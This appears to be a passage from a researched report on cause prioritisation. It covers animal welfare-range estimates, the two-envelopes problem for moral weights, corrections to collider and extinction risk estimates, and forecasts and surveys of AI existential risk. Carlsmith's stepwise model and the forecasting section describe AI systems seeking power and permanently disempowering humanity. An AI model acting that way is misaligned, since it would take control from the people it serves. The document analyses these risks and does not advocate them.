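A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given moment. In research from 2021 to 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to humans. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the work, gave a fuller account in the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024).

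Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the team looked for signs of it. They considered theories that pleasure and pain help an animal learn, compare options or notice what matters, then searched the literature for more than 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings. For example, a human's heart rate changes about twice as much as a chicken's in response to painful heat. Hens react when their chicks are distressed, but shrimp show no such reaction to their young.

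Rethink Priorities used several models and a Monte Carlo simulation to turn the results into numbers. It left out a model that treats all species as equal, because critics could say it favoured animals. It then gave some weight to the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than humans, since they can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow. It also adjusted for the probability of sentience, the capacity to feel anything. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* lists average probabilities of 0.876 for chickens and 0.466 for bees.

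| Species | Middle estimate (median) | Range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The team found it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but saw no principled way to change the scores, and it calls the estimates placeholders. The estimates don't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because they compare feelings at a moment and people live far longer. Expected value is calculated from the mean, but 0.332 is a median. The mean for chickens, assuming they are sentient, is 0.46. Multiplying that by the 0.876 probability of sentience gives about 0.40, which would raise the campaign's score by about a fifth.

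The largest assumption is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Rethink Priorities argues that giving it up would cut the animals' weights by about two thirds at most, which would still leave the hens about 13 times ahead of nets. This argument relies on a thought experiment about extreme suffering, and *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* objects that severe pain also wrecks friendships and projects, so it is hard to tell which loss matters more. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them only pleasure, which suggests that they care a great deal about other things.

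*Weighing Animal Worth* raises a different worry, that people who choose to research animals' moral weights already care a lot about animals. It predicts that a team chosen without regard to how much its members care about animals would reach much lower figures. Some of Rethink Priorities' choices do lower the weights, such as treating missing data as evidence against sentience, but nobody has an independent measurement to check the result against.

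### Neuron counts

Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 250 million. If moral weight is proportional to neurons, a chicken's is about 0.003 of a human's, a hundredth of the figure Rethink Priorities uses. At that weight the campaign is worth about 7 DALYs per $1,000, a third as much as nets. titotal assumed more hens per dollar and found the two about equal.

The gap between neuron counts and estimated welfare ranges is much wider for small animals. A shrimp has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a human, while Fischer's team puts its average welfare range at 0.2 if it is sentient. Estimates that use only features of the nervous system, not behaviour, fall between the two, at 0.037 for chickens and about 0.0009 for shrimp.

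A larger brain may plausibly produce more intense feeling, or more of it, but a clever animal may also need less pain to keep it out of trouble, because it can work out what is dangerous. In *But didn't RP prove that cortical neuron counts are fake?*, a co-author of Rethink Priorities' article on neuron counts says they strongly favoured using them at first and changed position after further research. But the case against using neuron counts alone does not rule out the low weights they imply for hens. A donor who gives those weights a credence of even a few per cent needs a way to combine them with the high ones, and the obvious method fails.

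### Why the average depends on the unit

Suppose a donor is evenly split between two views. A hen's year counts for 0.5 of a human's on one view and 0.001 on the other. In human units, a hen's average moral weight is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.25.

If we measure in hen years instead, a human year is worth 2 on the first view and 1,000 on the second, or 501 on average. A hen is then worth 1/501 of a human, or about 0.002. This is about 125 times less than before, even though the donor's beliefs haven't changed. The table applies both methods to $1,000, using the 2,400 units of hen pain from the earlier calculation.

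| Unit | Option | If a hen counts 0.5 | If a hen counts 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human life-years | Nets | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human life-years | Campaign | 1,200 | 2.4 | about 600 |
| Hen life-years | Nets | 40 | 20,000 | about 10,000 |
| Hen life-years | Campaign | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The campaign is 30 times as good as nets in human units, but nets are about four times as good as the campaign in hen units. Each calculation favours the species not used as the unit, because it holds the unit species' value fixed and allows the other's to become very large.

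The puzzle takes its name from a game with two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. A player who picks one can reason that the other is equally likely to hold half or double the amount, and so holds 1.25 times as much on average. That seems to justify switching, but the same reasoning would then justify switching back. With money, the mistake is easy to find. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching either gains or loses $10. The player's reasoning treats the amount in the chosen envelope as a fixed unit, but it is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

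Brian Tomasik argues in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* that the solution works only for uncertainty about facts. If a donor has one measure of pleasure but doesn't know how much of it elephants have, an ordinary average over the possibilities is correct. But if the donor is unsure whether brain size matters morally, each view has its own scale of value. Multiplying every number on one view by 1,000 doesn't change what that view recommends, but it can change which view dominates the average.

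Karnofsky met the same problem in 2018, when working out how Open Philanthropy should divide its money. If value is measured in human lives, a 10% credence that a chicken counts for at least 1% of a human gives chickens a weight of at least 0.1%, which he thought would send a great deal of money to animals. But if the unit is a chicken life instead, a 10% credence that only humans matter has nearly the same effect as certainty, because on that view a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens. He found the human unit more intuitive, since more seems to be at stake in the world if animals count, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

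### Holding the human side fixed

Shiller defends the human unit in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* (2024). He argues that people know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and no discovery about neurons will change how it feels, so only the hen's side of the comparison is uncertain. He adds that Fischer's project assumes a single moral theory, hedonism, and that its only uncertainty is about which traits indicate strong feelings. This is uncertainty about facts, and Tomasik agrees that averaging can handle that kind.

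Michael St. Jules makes a similar case in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). If scientists found that humans had 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, nobody would conclude that human pain mattered less than they had thought. He had been very sceptical of such comparisons until about the end of 2023.

A commenter on Shiller's post objected that an alien could use the same argument. Two spaceships meet, an accident throws one crew member from each into space, and only one can be rescued. The human pilot thinks that aliens may have a tenth as many neurons as humans (25%), the same number (50%) or ten times as many (25%). In human units, an alien's expected worth is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or about three humans. The alien pilot, reasoning the same way, concludes that a human is worth about three aliens. Each pilot would abandon their own crewmate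 to rescue the other's, although their situations are identical.

Shiller answered that the pilots' situations are not quite identical, since each knows what their own experience is like but has no access to the other's. That may make the disagreement rational, but it is still odd that each side's ignorance about the other raises the other's value. Carl Shulman had made a related complaint about Fischer's results. If humans are the fixed unit, the theory that feeling grows steeply with brain size implies that small animals are worth almost nothing, so it barely affects the average, however plausible it is.

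The human unit therefore seems defensible for someone whose only doubt is how much a hen feels. The case for it is much weaker when the doubt is about what matters. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives a toy example. If hedonism is true, nets produce 1 unit of good and animal campaigns 500. If it is false, because people's wish to go on living also matters, nets produce 1,000 and the campaigns 1. With equal credence in each view, nets average about 500 and the campaigns about 250. The campaigns average less, despite being 500 times better if hedonism is true, because the value of saving a person differs between the views. Using the human unit assumes that this value is the same on both.

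St. Jules accepts part of this. He would use several human reference points, such as a particular pain or desire, calculate expected weights relative to each, and combine the results by bargaining instead of averaging. He thinks this would still favour animals quite strongly, since most moral reasons for helping humans might apply to chickens with at least a small fraction of the force. In his example, a 50% chance that they apply with a hundredth of the force gives a weight of 0.005. That weight easily favoured the campaign when donors believed a dollar spared 200 hens, but at 10 hens per dollar it is below the 0.008 at which the campaign and nets tie.

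### Treating the views as incomparable

Tomasik concludes that there is no correct exchange rate between moral views. He prefers to imagine a parliament in his head, where one faction counts a chicken as two thirds of a human, another counts it as a tenth, and the two divide the resources and make deals. Karnofsky also thought the views might use different units of value. He added that some people distrust explicit moral weights and so fall back on ordinary opinion, which gives chickens little or no weight. He objected that putting a probability on their view and averaging it in uses the method they distrust. He therefore favoured giving each view its own share of the money.

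Another approach is to normalise, or rescale every view to a common size before averaging. The simplest version sets each view's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Tomasik applied it to a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from pain, where one view counts an elephant the same as a human and the other counts it as a quarter of a human. Helping the elephants scores 2/3 on the first view and 1/3 on the second, while helping the human scores 1/3 and 2/3, so the options tie if both views get equal weight.

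Tomasik rejects the method as a general rule because it would usually lead someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or that of all animals to act selfishly. It is far easier to move one person a given share of the way to their best possible life than to do the same for all animals. MacAskill points out that the method also fails for views with no best or worst outcome. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to scale each view's scores so that they vary equally across the options. Because the choice between nets and hens has only two options, both methods make the gap between them the same size on each view. A donor evenly split between the views would therefore be indifferent, and any other donor would follow the view they thought more likely.

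A geometric mean also gives the same answer in either unit. The square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is about 0.022, which makes the campaign nearly three times as good as nets. But if any view gives hens a weight of exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, however small the credence in that view.

### Chickens, shrimp and insects

The weights matter even more within animal welfare. Suppose that $1 million helps 50 million chickens, 1.5 billion shrimp or 1 billion insects, and that the chances that these animals are sentient are 90%, 40% and 35%. These are round figures close to ones Rethink Priorities has used. Ignoring differences in how much each animal gains, the expected value is the number of animals times the chance of sentience times the welfare range.

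Some donors are averse to the risk of achieving nothing. Doubt about sentience creates a severe risk of this kind because it applies to every animal at once. If shrimp feel nothing, helping 1.5 billion of them achieved nothing, and helping more would not have reduced that risk. One way to represent this aversion is to square the probability of success, or cube it for a stronger aversion, which penalises long shots most. The scores below are in millions.

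| Welfare ranges used | Attitude to risk | Chickens | Shrimp | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's team (0.46, 0.2, 0.2) | neutral | 21 | 120 | 70 |
| Fischer's team | averse (squared) | 19 | 48 | 25 |
| Fischer's team | strongly averse (cubed) | 17 | 19 | 9 |
| Nervous system only (0.037, 0.0009, 0.0006) | neutral | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nervous system only | averse (squared) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

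With the higher ranges, shrimp rank first by a wide margin for a neutral donor. Aversion narrows their lead. Cubing the probabilities moves chickens ahead of insects and almost level with shrimp, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power would put chickens first. With the ranges based on the nervous system, chickens rank first at every level of aversion, and their lead grows as aversion increases.

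Caution can also be a reason to favour shrimp and insects. People farm these animals in such enormous numbers that the worst case is the one in which they do suffer. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst possible state of the world, rather than a wasted grant, should therefore give that possibility extra weight and favour these animals more than a risk-neutral donor would.

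## Collider disasters and extinction from AI: correcting a risk estimate up or down

Researchers can count the hens that leave cages and the children who sleep under nets, but they have no past human extinctions to count. The value of trying to prevent extinction therefore depends on a probability that they have to derive from theory or judge. Ord and colleagues examined how such estimates can go wrong, using the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that the collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A safety analysis by physicists found no significant risk, and Ord and colleagues asked how much to trust that finding.

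### The chance that the argument is wrong

Their formula is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The averaging rule for model uncertainty, with one model in which the argument holds and one in which it fails, then gives the total risk: P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). Physicists who publish a figure for the risk are giving P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. They can allow for doubts about particular steps, but not for the whole chance that their argument is wrong, because estimating that takes a further argument. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible only sets the first term to zero, leaving the risk in the case where the proof is wrong.

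In the paper's example, allowing for the chance that the argument was flawed raised a published risk estimate from one in a billion to just over one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

How often do scientific arguments fail? Retraction rates gave the authors a rough lower bound of one in a thousand. To do better, they split an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations:

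P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

If the three probabilities were 0.999, 0.99 and 0.99, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 2%. The historical record has examples of each kind of failure:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
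- **Model.** The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues inferred that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

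These rates overstate the problem in one respect, because most of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, and few of those would overturn a paper's conclusion. The formula depends on how often a paper has a flaw, like the hundredfold error in the deworming spreadsheet, that is large enough to make the published probability wrong. Nobody has good data on that.

### Two colliders

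The argument that natural collisions show colliders to be safe had already failed once, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which started in 2000. Some feared it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis along these lines put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

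Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis was meant to establish. The physicist Adrian Kent did not find the bound reassuring even if it was sound. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he multiplied the bound of 2 in a billion a year by ten years of operation and 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The bound was an upper limit, though, and the true risk could have been far lower.

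When the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however often planets were destroyed. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrects for this by using the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator does, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

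Experts had relied on a flawed argument about the end of the world, but correcting it lowered their estimate of the risk. This is one case, and Ord and colleagues note that the correction depends on a complicated model of planet formation. Still, it shows that a safety argument can be wrong even when the activity it defends is safe, so the formula needs a separate number for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

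The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the Geneva collider is safe. Several theories predict that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and done visible damage long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because the arguments share some physics.

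Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper about how courts should handle such cases, reports that Mangano put the odds of a disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. The paper argues that a number like this is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. Once the formula includes that chance, it makes no practical difference whether the estimate is 1 in 10⁹ or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

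Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the second term of the formula has to be below 0.00000015. Even if the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought so low a figure needed a substantial argument to justify it, and that the safety report should not settle the question. They also expected CERN to go ahead without further analysis, which it did.

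### Why the fallback number carries the weight

The last number in the formula, P(X|not A), is the fallback, the probability one would use if the argument turned out to be worthless. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a billion and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the fallback is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 10 million, which is roughly a hundred times the model's estimate.

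Doubt can also lower an estimate. Suppose a different model gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, but its reader puts only 50% trust in it and has a fallback estimate of 1%. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 15.5%, about half the model's figure. The table keeps the trust in each model fixed and varies the fallback estimate.

| Fallback | Model gives 1 in a billion, trusted at 99.9% | Model gives 30%, trusted at 50% |
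|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 15.0% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 15.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 15.0% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 20.0% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 40.0% |

From the third row down, the answer in the middle column is the fallback divided by a thousand, and the model's own figure no longer affects it. In the right-hand column, a small fallback barely matters because half of the 30% remains even if the fallback is zero. A sceptic who wants that estimate below 1% has to trust the model at about 3% or less. Doubt can therefore make a tiny probability thousands of times larger, but it can shrink a large one only in proportion to the trust lost. A fallback above 30% would raise the second estimate too.

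Allowing for a flawed argument can also lower an estimate that is close to certainty. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. Someone who accepts the argument for that figure, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is flawed and would then put the risk at 50%, should arrive at about 99.5%. This raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe from 0.01% to about 0.5%, making it about fifty times as large.

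The obvious criticism is that the fallback is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the collider. A physicist could fairly complain that they replace a careful calculation with a made-up number, since changing the fallback from one in a million to one in a thousand makes the total a thousand times larger.

Leaving the fallback out is also a guess, though, because it assumes either that the argument cannot be flawed or that the risk would be the same if it were. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, adds that the engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers have to work with rough expert judgements whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

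A related worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel out. This implies that a fallback needs some reason behind it. The collider has such a reason, because physicists had themselves proposed that black holes might form, but the formula does not determine how far above zero that reason should push the fallback. The formula is good for showing that a published figure of one in a billion is too confident, but much worse for providing a replacement.

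The paper also applies its method to its own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and readers should accept published figures as they stand, the one-in-a-billion estimate in its example still rises to about one in 10 million.

### What humanity's survival record can show

A base rate is the natural fallback. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived one from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−μt).

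1. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, μt is 200,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 14. The chance of surviving this long is about one in a million, so a risk this high is almost impossible to believe.
2. At 1 in 87,000 a year, μt is 2.3 and the chance of surviving is about 10%. The true risk is probably lower than this.
3. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. Using its record instead, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

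This record has the same defect as the cosmic-ray argument, because only survivors can study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much that matters by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction were very likely, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually fast, and so would have a short history. A long history is therefore still good evidence of low risk, and in their simplest model the correction raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail only if science was very unlikely to appear early, for example if it always took 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

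The fossil record gives similar figures, but another reference class (the set of comparable cases used to get the base rate) gives a very different one. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) revives the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. A random draw has a 5% chance of being among the first 5% of people, so there is a 95% chance that the total will stay below 2 trillion. Combined with birth rates, reasoning of this kind gives an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year in this century.

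| Reference class | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, almost certain bound | below 1 in 14,000 | below 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, likely bound | below 1 in 87,000 | below 0.11% |
| Genus *Homo*, likely bound | below 1 in 870,000 | below 0.012% |
| Mammal species, highest estimate from fossils | 1.8 in a million | 0.018% |
| Mass extinctions (18 in 541 million years) | 1 in 30 million | 0.0003% |
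| All humans who will ever live, by order of birth | 1 in 500 | 18% |

The Doomsday argument is controversial because it assumes that each of us is a random draw, and its answer changes with who belongs in the draw. People who reject it are left with a risk well below 1% a century. But that is only the risk from nature, because the first five rows cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. We can't infer the risk of nuclear war from 200,000 years without nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times the almost certain bound.

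The record still helps in estimating risks that are partly natural. Someone who thinks natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as before. The same comparison can't be made for AI, since the old risk was zero.

### The several meanings of "outside view"

People who distrust detailed predictions about AI often appeal to the "outside view". In psychology, the term meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at the statistics of similar ones. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to surveys or markets, adjusting an estimate by feel to offset a suspected bias, and reacting that an idea sounds like science fiction. Forecasting research supports the original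 method, and he thinks the others gain credibility from sharing its name. He would rather people named the method they were using.

Some readers on LessWrong defended the phrase. One thought it marks a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, as long as nobody treats the first as more scientific by default. This seems right, but Kokotajlo's main complaint still applies to AI, because there are no past encounters with machines more capable than humans to take statistics from.

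Forecasters are left with analogy. If they compare AI to other technologies, the base rate of extinction is zero across a long list of inventions. If they compare it to the arrival of a more capable species, the precedents include other human species that *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive extinct. If they consider AI a technology that enthusiasts have always oversold, they will look at failed predictions instead. The choice of analogy largely determines the estimate before they consider any evidence about AI.

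### A detailed model of catastrophe from AI

People who argue that the risk is high usually describe a mechanism. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one such argument into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument concerns AI systems that can plan and act in the world well enough to gain power.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
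| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Making safe ones is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

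Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His model has the weakness that Karnofsky saw in Hanson's chain of guesses about cryonics. People who are unsure about a step tend to guess a probability near the middle, and six guesses of 60% multiply to about 5% whatever the subject. AI might also cause a catastrophe by a route outside the chain. The formula for flawed arguments applies here as it does to colliders, but the published figure is large enough to affect the result. A reader's trust in the model therefore matters about as much as the estimate they would use if the model is wrong.

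### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could bring the two sides together. The 169 participants included 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote down their reasons.

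The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they scored the long-range forecasts by how well each person predicted the others' forecasts, and gave prizes for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

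Extinction meant a population below 5,000, and many sceptics relied on that definition. They argued that two million people live in the Sahara, that isolated tribes need nothing from the rest of the world, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. A world where a few million people survive with no say in their future would not count as extinction, although most researchers would call it an existential catastrophe. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about an outcome the question left out.

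Hardly any participants changed their minds, even though they were paid for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. It makes more sense if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

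Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19%. Participants also described groups in which few people joined the discussion. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, which would support the low figures if predicting one's peers is a sign of good judgement. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members talk a lot.

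The numbers also depend on how the question is worded. When the organisers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The estimates of experts who had thought about the subject for years would probably change much less, but nobody has shown by how much.

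### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the forecasts about AI had been poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
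| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given each actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one surprise about language models explains most of them, so the true ratio is somewhere between about 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1.

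This is evidence about the speed of progress, and its link to extinction is weaker. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled but was still only a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do.

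Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule of always predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between the two. The next results are due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then say that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

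A later project brought 22 people from the two camps together to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much, and that answering the best short-term question they found would close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides' forecasts were closer over a thousand years than over one century. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* usually accepts the average forecast, but makes an exception for existential risk. Nobody has good data on whether people who predict next year well can also predict the distant future.

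### The most recent surveys

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are out of date. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median expert's estimates rise to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

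Other surveys cover different outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. People attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a similar question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but its definition of catastrophe included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

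| Who | When | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
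| 59 leaders in work on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The last group chose their careers because they think the risk is high, so their median reflects who joins the field as much as it reflects the risk. People who think the risk is negligible rarely study it, so their view is missing from the expert samples. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI systems the 2023 question, but their answer is not an independent check, because language models learn from texts in which people quote these same figures.

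Individual estimates differ far more than the medians do. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists recent estimates by AI researchers ranging from over 10% within a decade to 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, gives 10% to 20%, though Scribner reports that he also said anybody who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

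A guess can still go into the formula if the person making it allows for being wrong. A sceptic whose own arguments lead to 0.38%, but who gives 10% credence to the view of the people at 25%, should estimate the risk at 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.8%, which is seven times the starting figure. Someone at 25% who gives the sceptics even odds of being right should come down to 12.7%. The two estimates start 66 times apart and end up less than five times apart, although neither person has learned anything new about AI. The calculation treats the estimates as answers to the same question, which they are not, and both credences are invented. But it shows that much of the original gap remains only if each side is nearly certain that the other is mistaken, and four months of paid argument gave neither side good grounds for that certainty.

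## Reducing extinction risk: does a small chance of a vast future settle the matter?

People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about how much lowering it is worth. If humanity might otherwise last for millions of years, preventing extinction protects everyone who would live in that time as well as the 8 billion people alive now. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and reducing extinction risk is their standard example. Many of them also think the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs are in tension, because a world in great danger probably has a short future even if it escapes the next disaster.

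### The constant-risk model

Thorstad starts with a simple model from Toby Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century. Both are constant, and a century counts only if humanity survives it.

1. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The future is therefore worth v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].
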